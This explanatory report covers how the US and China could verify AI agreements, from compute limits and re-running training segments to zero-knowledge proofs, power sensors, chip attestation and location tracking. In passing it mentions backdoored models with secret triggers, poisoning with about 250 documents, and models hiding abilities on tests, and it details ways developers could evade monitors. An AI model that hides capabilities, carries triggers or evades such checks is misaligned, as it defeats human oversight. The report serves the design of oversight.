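China already requires companies to give regulators access, mainly through documents and test queries. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. They must state the type of algorithm and how they use it, and submit a risk assessment, but the public sees only a short summary of the filing.

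Rules from August 2023 also require similar generative AI services to pass a security assessment. If officials ask, a company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, how people labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. It must also give "necessary" technical and data support. The rules don't routinely require source code or weights, but the word "necessary" is broad enough for officials to request them.

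A technical standard requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The company tests its model on 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones. Officials also put questions to the models. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the process.

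The same rules apply to foreign companies that offer such a service to the public in China. Many avoid submitting their own model by using an approved Chinese one. In 2025, Tesla chose models from DeepSeek and ByteDance for the voice assistant in its Chinese cars, and Samsung has used Baidu's in phones. A company that does this keeps its own model from the regulators but can't sell that model in China.

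A similar American registry would be cheap and would show officials which Chinese models each product uses, but it would do little to uncover hidden behaviour. China's tests mainly check whether a model says things the government forbids, and a model with a secret trigger could pass all of them.

### When the product changes after the inspection

If an American laboratory certifies the Chinese car's driving software on Monday and the maker sends out a new version on Tuesday, the certificate no longer covers the software in the car. The Huawei centre had this problem even with products that changed more slowly. Huawei issued patches that changed a large part of a product, and in 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four telephone companies. It completed 42 product evaluations that year, or about one for each member of staff. If 20 carmakers each sent one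 update a month, inspectors would have 240 to examine every year.

One remedy is for the laboratory to add its own signature to each version it approves, and for the car to reject any file without that signature. This takes little effort and prevents an unapproved update from being installed unnoticed, but the laboratory still has to decide whether to sign each new version.

An updated product requires re-testing, which is much easier for ordinary code than for a model. If the maker's builds are consistent, inspectors can compare the two versions and read only the lines that changed. Retraining a network can change almost every weight, so comparing the files doesn't show which behaviours are new. The laboratory would have to run all its simulated scenes again, which computers could do overnight. It would also need to keep some scenes secret so that the maker couldn't train the network to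 pass them.

A domestic update server gives inspectors time to do this work. The maker sends each version to an American operator, which holds it until the laboratory has signed it and then releases it to a few cars first. The server can also ensure that every car of the same model gets the same file, which would make it harder to send a special version to one official's car. For urgent repairs, the operator could release small security fixes after a quick check and examine them fully afterwards, provided it could reverse them.

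The three remedies work best together. A government could reserve the full procedure for software that affects steering, brakes or outgoing data. China already has part of such a system. Since February 2025, carmakers there have had to register over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before sending them.

None of this covers a model that runs on the maker's own servers. If the car's voice assistant gets its answers from Shanghai, the maker can replace the model there without sending the car anything. The American government would have to either require a local copy of the model or settle for testing its answers from time to time.

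Friedman's smart hip, which learns from its owner's movements, would change even without an update. The laboratory couldn't certify its future weights, but it could certify a short, separate program that limits how far the joint can stiffen. That program would be simple enough for a person to read, and it would protect the patient whatever the network had learned.

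## How could each country check the other's development of advanced AI?

The United States and China can't yet verify compliance with detailed rules about what happens inside each other's data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that five years of serious effort could make this possible. The tools exist mostly as designs and small prototypes. They are better for checking how much computing went into a model than what the model can do or what its developers have learned.

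A frontier model is harder to inspect than Huawei's equipment, which British inspectors could take apart. The model may never leave its developer's data centre, and the developer can't safely hand over the weights.

### From an aim to a checkable claim

A promise to "develop AI safely" is too vague to check. The two governments could more easily check a promise that no developer will take a training run beyond 10^25 operations without first giving the model an agreed set of tests. Inspectors could then measure the number of operations and look for evidence that the developer ran the tests.

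A developer could still evade the limit under that wording by training a model for 9 × 10^24 operations, stopping, and starting a "new" run of the same length from the same weights. Neither run would exceed the limit, but together they would put 1.8 × 10^25 operations into the model. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all the operations used to produce a set of weights, and probably also those used to train any larger model that supplied training examples. The tests are also a weak point, because Taylor and colleagues could not reliably tell which of their models were hiding abilities.

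Engineers tend to start from narrower claims. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a firm that builds verification equipment, gives three examples: that a group of chips only runs finished models (inference) and does no training, that the chips run a particular model that has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. A government could confirm the first claim without learning much about its rival's methods, but confirming the third requires evidence about those methods, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

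Researchers from China, the United States and Europe set out options in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November. The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. Broadly, oversight depends on people who visit sites, read records and question staff. Proofs let a government check a result mathematically without seeing everything behind it. Infrastructure means equipment in or around the data centre that produces evidence while the chips are working. The paper stresses that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing before either country could rely on them.

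How much the two countries can verify also depends on the kind of agreement. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify a project in which they pool AI resources, but expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work. For rules on data centres, they deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers can split a large training run among many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and the treaty covers secret military and intelligence work. Their optimism therefore doesn't rely on favourable technical conditions, but it does require both governments to pay for new equipment and let the other side examine it.

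### What inspectors can learn by counting chips

Suppose China declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of their maximum. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 operations.

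An American inspector who knew only the number of chips, their speed and the dates could calculate that the centre, even at full speed, could not have done more than about 2.6 × 10^25 operations that month. If the treaty's limit were 10^26, the inspector could rule out a violation at that site during that month without reading any code.

With a limit of 10^25, the same count would not show whether China had complied. China could have used the chips that month to train one model that just exceeded the limit, or to answer questions for millions of customers. The inspector would need evidence of what the chips were doing and that China had no other chips working on the same model.

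### Finding undeclared data centres

A list of declared sites is useful only if the other government can detect undeclared ones. Satellites can photograph new buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. Ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. That load stands out in the countryside but not beside an aluminium smelter, which can use hundreds of megawatts.

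*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to enforce AI agreements, uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as a scale at which outsiders can detect a hidden facility. It acknowledges that the figure rests on a single analysis of open sources and that few researchers have studied deliberate concealment. Intelligence agencies can presumably detect smaller sites, but they don't publish how small. If developers can split up training as easily as Harack and colleagues assume, a country could put 500 chips in each of 20 buildings, each using no more electricity than a hospital.

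Tracking AI chips would help, because few factories can make them. Inspectors could compare the number of chips that left a factory with the number in declared data centres. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce these checks in about a year. But American export records would miss the chips that China makes for itself, and neither country has a complete count of the chips already smuggled.

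### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Once a site is on the list, inspectors can visit it, count the chips and see how the cables connect them. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Inspectors are more useful for checking the equipment, comparing records and asking staff to explain discrepancies.

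Inspectors can also learn too much. In autumn 2026 the American evaluator METR used access to Anthropic's internal information to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could accelerate other AI developers. A reader in Beijing therefore has to trust METR's judgement. A Chinese inspector with METR's access could judge the evidence directly, but would also learn the information that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors.

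Whistleblowers might reveal a project that inspectors don't know to look for. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) proposes legal protection for employees, among other mechanisms. Harack and colleagues think countries could set up whistleblower schemes relatively quickly, but would not base an agreement on them alone. An engineer who told a rival government about a secret military project could face an espionage charge in either country, so the people with the most important information would have the strongest reasons to keep quiet. The two governments could make it legal to report violations to a joint body, but employees would have to trust them to keep that promise.

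### Re-running parts of a training run

A developer could instead keep a detailed record of each training run and let the other government test samples of it. Developers already save copies of the weights at intervals during training, and the record would use these copies to divide the run into segments. It would contain the starting weights, data, code and resulting weights for each segment.

The developer would keep the record at first, compute a short digital fingerprint of each segment's files, and give only the fingerprints to the other government. Cryptographers call this a commitment. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprints, but if the developer later produces an altered file, it won't match its fingerprint.

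The inspectors then pick segments at random. They must do this after the developer has sealed the record, since otherwise the developer could prepare genuine files for those segments and falsify the rest. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the developer sends the encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints. They could then load the starting weights, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the recorded one. The inspectors learn only whether the two results match.

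Inspectors who re-run 300 randomly chosen segments have about a 95% chance of catching a developer who has falsified 1% of the segments in the record. Each segment chosen has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The number of segments inspectors need to check depends on the share that are false and hardly at all on the length of the run. If the 10^25-operation run had 100,000 equal segments, re-running 300 would take 0.3% of the original computing. A hundred similar chips could do it in about nine days.

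Inspectors would need more samples to find a smaller deception, about 3,000 for the same confidence if only 0.1% of the segments were false. If the developer had falsified a single segment out of 100,000, a sample of 300 would almost certainly miss it. That may be acceptable for a compute limit, because a developer can't hide much extra training in one segment. It is a bigger problem for detecting hidden behaviour, because the 250 or so documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger could fit in one segment.

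Re-running an honest developer's calculation may not give exactly the same result, because computers round off numbers and the result can depend on the order in which the chips add them. Engineers can make the chips add in a fixed order, but this slows the calculation somewhat. They could also accept small differences, but then they would have to show that a cheat couldn't hide anything useful within the tolerance.

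Pilots of this approach have begun. Amodo is building a system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that copies network traffic and re-runs some of the work. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so the testbed is more informative than a demonstration by the equipment's designers. Both projects are far smaller than a frontier data centre.

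The neutral data centre is further from being ready. It would hold model weights and training data from both countries, which would make it one of the most valuable targets in the world for spies, including those of the countries guarding it. According to Harack and colleagues, researchers still need to work out a realistic plan for building one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) presents a Machine Intelligence Research Institute design for equipment that countries could add to existing data centres. It is a working draft and invites experts to find its mistakes.

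### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so the secret files wouldn't have to be sent anywhere. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a woman wants to convince him that they differ without revealing which is red. He shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them to her again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can therefore be almost certain that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which is red.

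The developer's computer translates the AI model's calculation into a huge set of equations. The checking program tests random combinations of these equations, and a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The developer commits to the model's weights in advance, so the proof shows that those weights produced a specific answer.

Until recently, proving that a large model had been run as claimed took far too much computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. In November, Anthropic and several outside researchers released FlashProve, a prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead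 of about 72 times per chip, rising to 94 under the heaviest load. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, and checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors.

With an overhead of 72 times, proving every answer would still take too much computing. But inspectors could ask for proofs of one in every thousand answers, chosen after the model had given them, which would add only about 7% to the computing needed. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development.

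FlashProve doesn't prove anything about training. If training had the same overhead, proving the whole 10^25-operation run would occupy 720,000 chips for a month. The team used a proof assistant to show that the method is sound in principle, but doesn't promise that the formal version exactly matches the running code. The checker also usually has to know the structure of the calculation, such as the number of layers in the network, which many frontier companies keep secret.

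Chinese researchers are working on the same technique. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Zhejiang University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ant Group. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes the policy argument for this approach in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, which favours tamper-evident records and points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Having two independent groups of experts makes it more likely that each government could have its own people check the mathematics instead of accepting the other's word.

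### Detecting work that nobody recorded

A developer can pass every test of its records and still cheat by leaving something out. With 10,000 chips, it could keep a perfect record of a training run on 8,000 and train a secret model on the other 2,000. Neither re-running the recorded training nor a zero-knowledge proof would reveal the second model, because both check only the work that the developer has declared. Inspectors have to account for all the chips all the time, which requires equipment in the data centre.

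The two countries could record all the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Harack and colleagues propose inspected network devices that would produce fingerprints of all the traffic, which inspectors could later compare with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version that doesn't require a processor both countries trust. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months, whereas new functions inside the chips would take years to design and bring into wide use. They are less sure how much money and time it would take to install network devices in every large data centre.

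Electricity use is a second source of evidence, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current going to a chip during 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, using a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable. A program learned the current patterns of idling and inference and raised an alarm when the current didn't match them. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised by five methods. When training alternated with declared inference, the program detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

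The method could be cheap, but inspectors would need a way to handle its false alarms. The program raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. One alarm isn't enough to estimate a rate with confidence, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips or use re-running to sort the alarms automatically. They would also have to control the first recording, from which the program learns what normal work looks like. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the program could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. The operator might worry about what else the current reveals, since researchers have extracted encryption keys from power measurements.

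A sensor like this suits an agreement to stop training altogether, where any training is a violation. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) warns against putting most of the field's effort into verifying this kind of agreement. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is technically harder, but it would let some training continue. The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training rewards the better ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, which looks like ordinary inference. A developer could do that part openly in a data centre with sensors and adjust the model's weights somewhere else.

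Such tools are not ready yet. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is easy to verify that a data centre has no power, but shutting one down also ends all its permitted uses, such as medical research and customer service. These losses would give both governments a reason to invest in better tools, but also a reason not to sign a treaty.

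### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, has drafted a complete agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless developers first solve major safety problems. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades, but people could keep using existing models.

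The draft has two compute thresholds. The times below assume chips like those in the earlier example, again running at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Compute in a training run | Rule above this level | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it | Time for 16 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | Approval and monitoring | 42 minutes | 18 days |
| 10^24 operations | Prohibition | 3 days | 5 years |

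The upper threshold is low by current standards. According to estimates used by Scher and colleagues, training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek's R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so nobody could train either model the same way again under this limit.

The table uses sixteen chips because the draft would ban larger groups of H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would find existing chips, register new ones as they left the factory and give inspectors ongoing physical access. The limit seems reasonable for a single owner, who would need five years to reach the prohibited level. But if ten owners could train one model together over the internet, they would need only about six months, so the coalition would also have to look for cooperation among small sites.

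The draft would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to interview. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research. Work on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

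Restrictions on research would be the hardest part of the plan for inspectors to verify. A researcher could develop an idea on paper, try it on a few unmonitored chips, and wait until the agreement collapsed to use it openly. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing alone would fail as algorithms improved. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published studies of verification could also help people evade detection.

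Critics might also object that the plan gives governments new powers over their own citizens. A state that keeps a register of AI researchers and questions them regularly could use those powers against dissidents. In reply, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers and shared international controls. They also argue that the current course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument depends on their prediction about AI. A government that expects AI to advance more slowly, or expects to control it, would see the plan as a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from an uncertain danger.

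Because the draft agreement leaves the chips in place, a country that withdrew could start training at once and, with its 10,000 chips, would pass the prohibited level in three days. Building a much more capable model would take longer, but perhaps not long enough for sanctions to work. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which could delay a violator by a decade or more, but rejected the idea partly so that people could keep using existing AI. Their enforcement measures start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the offending project. The later steps would be extremely dangerous between two nuclear powers, so the agreement would depend heavily on neither country wanting to leave it.

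Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and they propose starting with measures that build confidence. There is now some support for preparing. IFP, an American think tank, notes that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That request is much weaker than a halt lasting decades, but meeting it would require many of the same tools.

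### Compute limits when algorithms improve

A compute limit works only as long as developers need that much computing to build a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough that its developer would no longer need approval. The limit on unmonitored chips would become outdated even sooner, because it would have to fall from 16 chips to less than one in about two and a half years to offer the same protection.

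Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once. They worry that another such invention could arrive with little warning. A threshold that looked cautious when the two governments signed could then be far too high.

Compute limits can still be useful, because researchers also need computing to test their ideas. A limit on the total computing available for AI, including experiments, would probably slow progress in algorithms as well as the training of large models. It would be harder to verify than a limit on single training runs, because inspectors would have to account for thousands of small experiments. The two countries could also lower their thresholds on a fixed schedule, or review them every six months, but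 each reduction would bring more computers under inspection.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based partly on a model's pretraining loss. Pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Companies would not go below an agreed loss until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. A better algorithm lowers the loss even with the same amount of computing, so a limit on loss would cover progress that a compute limit misses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss figures, although companies rarely share such figures, but points out that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage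 in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Two rival governments would have further trouble using loss as a measure, because it depends on the test text and a developer could choose text that made its model look weaker than it was. The inspectors would have to supply secret text and run the real model on it, probably in the neutral data centre, which does not yet exist. They would also need some assurance that the developer had submitted its best model.

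AI that does research poses a different problem, because a developer may be able to improve its algorithms without training anything. In a data centre full of such AI models, a sensor could correctly show that no chip was being used for training while the models worked out how to train a better successor with less computing. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to take effect before AI could automate much of AI research, and they warn that a later agreement would need more invasive controls on inference. Even people with inside access find it hard to judge how far AI has already sped up research. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

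## Could both countries trust the chips used for checking?

Neither government could safely base an agreement on the security features in today's AI chips. American firms design most advanced AI chips, so China would have to rely on its rival's hardware for accurate reports, and researchers have repeatedly broken similar features in other chips. Separate monitoring devices look more promising because each country can supply and check its own parts, but engineers have so far built only small prototypes.

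### How attestation works

Attestation lets a computer prove to a distant verifier that it is running specific, unmodified code, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains. Suppose a Chinese inspector wants to confirm that an Nvidia H100 in an American data centre is running agreed software that logs every training run. The H100 has the main parts this requires, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026): a built-in key, a check on its software at start-up, and signed reports. The process has four basic steps.

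1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into tiny fuses on the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the built-in control software) carries Nvidia's signature. It then computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads, and combines the fingerprints into one measurement.
3. The inspector sends a random number, and the chip signs the number and the measurement with its secret key. The number is different each time, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
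4. The inspector checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate and compares the measurement with the one that the agreed software should produce.

If everything matches, somebody with a genuine Nvidia chip's secret key has signed the right measurement. The inspector still has to assume that only the chip holds the key and that the chip measured its software correctly.

Nvidia could defeat the check by keeping copies of the keys and signing false reports. It could also issue a firmware update that reports the agreed measurement while the chip runs something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, points out that firmware helps measure itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own presence. A designer could also understate a chip's speed, which would make any count of operations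 inaccurate.

A state could order the designer to do these things, or tamper with chips in the factory. An attacker might hide a flaw in a circuit bought from another company, alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, or swap a piece of silicon inside the package. Nobody can patch such changes afterwards. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Ilhan and colleagues at Oxford surveyed the ways to verify how a chip was designed and made, and concluded that no single technique is enough against a highly capable adversary.

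The data centre's owner has physical access to the chip and might extract the key, for example by measuring the power the chip draws while computing. Baker and colleagues describe a mixed record for such protections. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Protection can improve. Publicly known methods of breaking into iPhones now work only on phones with software several years old. But a hardware flaw usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

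An American inspector would have the same difficulty with Chinese data centres that use Huawei's chips. If a data centre uses Nvidia's chips instead, the inspector has more reason to believe the reports, but the Chinese owner can't be sure what else the chips can do.

### The H20 dispute

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export limits. The US government had blocked its sale that April and had just agreed to allow it again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor.

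Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

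The regulator's fear had some basis in American conduct. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. Those trackers weren't part of the chips, so they don't show that the H20 had a backdoor. Beijing also had other reasons to discourage sales, including a wish to help Chinese chipmakers. But Chinese officials couldn't confirm Nvidia's denial by querying the chip, because its response would depend on Nvidia's keys and firmware.

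Both governments later eased their restrictions somewhat. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The following month, Beijing allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy it, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. But Nvidia's business in China did not recover. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that by May the company's forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing there. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers had fallen from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, and Chinese chipmakers had 41%. American export limits account for much of that decline, so the backdoor dispute can't explain it alone.

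*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allowed H200 chip sales to China case by case in early December 2026. Congress was preparing to ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

### How a chip can report its location

Satellite positioning works badly for AI chips because the signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative that uses "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends a signal to the chip, the chip returns a signed answer, and the server measures the delay.

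Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server in Singapore gets an answer from it after 6 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal covered at most 1,800 kilometres there and back. The chip must therefore be within 900 kilometres of Singapore, while the Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light.

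Slow responses are less useful for locating a chip. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, far enough to be in part of southern China, but a congested network in Malaysia could cause the same delay. If a smuggler left the chip disconnected, officials would know that it had stopped responding, but not where it was.

A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could leave a small device in Kuala Lumpur to answer the location-check signals while the chip worked in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests, but those tests give little evidence of how it would handle millions of chips or someone trying to imitate one.

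CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, favours tracking chips with timing signals backed by physical inspections. It expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, opposes tracking because it could create new security weaknesses and impose costs on American firms. He would rather vet customers and supervise resellers more closely. The two approaches are compatible, and officials need good customer records anyway to know where each chip belongs.

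### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted them.

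As alternatives to a timing signal, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits at the buyer's site and certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the approved version calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which could give an operator time to move incriminating chips. The bill does not require kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. That would give Beijing only limited reassurance, because not requiring these features is weaker than forbidding them.

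In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that, according to Foster, they never put this in writing. If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator had good reason to think tracking was technically possible, but that doesn't mean Nvidia had added it to the H20.

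The measure now has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House Republicans released the bill's text on December 8, 2026, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The text includes new requirements for companies to track their chips.

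### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A location check can't catch a Chinese company that uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet, because the chip is where it should be. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that until November 2026 such rentals were often legal, even for chips the company could not have bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that American officials had spent the summer mapping the practice after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

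On November 16, the Commerce Department announced an interim rule to close the loophole that let China use Nvidia chips remotely, citing "rapid advancements in cloud computing" (Slashdot, *US Closes Loophole That Allowed China To Remotely Access Nvidia Chips*, 2026). *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already told its overseas partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. The defence bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

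Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who the customer is, and a Chinese company could use a firm registered elsewhere to hide its identity. Data from the chip can show what it is running, but not who ultimately benefits.

### Export controls and a shared agreement

A compute limit would require much of the same information as export controls: how many chips exist, where they are and who uses them. Records of rented computing would be especially useful, because a developer could otherwise evade the limit by training in a third country. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses tools for gathering this information but deliberately leaves aside legal and sovereignty problems, which are where its use for export controls conflicts with its use for a compute limit.

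Under American export controls, the US government receives information, but Chinese officials get no matching view of American data centres. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US government run the tracking servers. Such an operator might satisfy Nvidia's customers in Malaysia, but China would have little reason to accept it as neutral. China could set up its own landmark servers and rely on the speed of light as much as the US could, but the signature identifying each chip would still depend on an American company's key.

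The conflict is sharper when a tool can enforce rules as well as check them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an international council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify how their owners were using them. Beijing objected to the same capability when it thought Washington might control it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also describe a milder arrangement in which chips need regular licences to keep working. The country that owns the chips would issue the licences, and the other country would monitor the process, so it could see how many chips were in use without being able to turn them off.

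Tracking could help build confidence if it allowed more trade. Baker and colleagues argue that checks on how buyers use chips could replace some blanket bans, which would give Chinese companies a reason to accept the checks. Congress is instead combining tracking with a ban on Blackwell sales, which would make China suspicious without letting it buy those chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. The H20 dispute is an early sign that they might not, and every buyer who switches to a Chinese chip leaves the American tracking system. The timing method and the experience of running it could still be useful in a shared agreement, but the keys and servers would need new owners.

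### Hardware that both countries could check

The two countries could jointly design a small security chip and publish the design. Baker and colleagues recommend devices that are identical for both countries and as simple as possible, so that experts can examine every part. Open designs for security modules already exist, but putting thoroughly vetted ones into leading AI chips remains an unsolved problem. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the module controls the AI chip and isn't a decoy.

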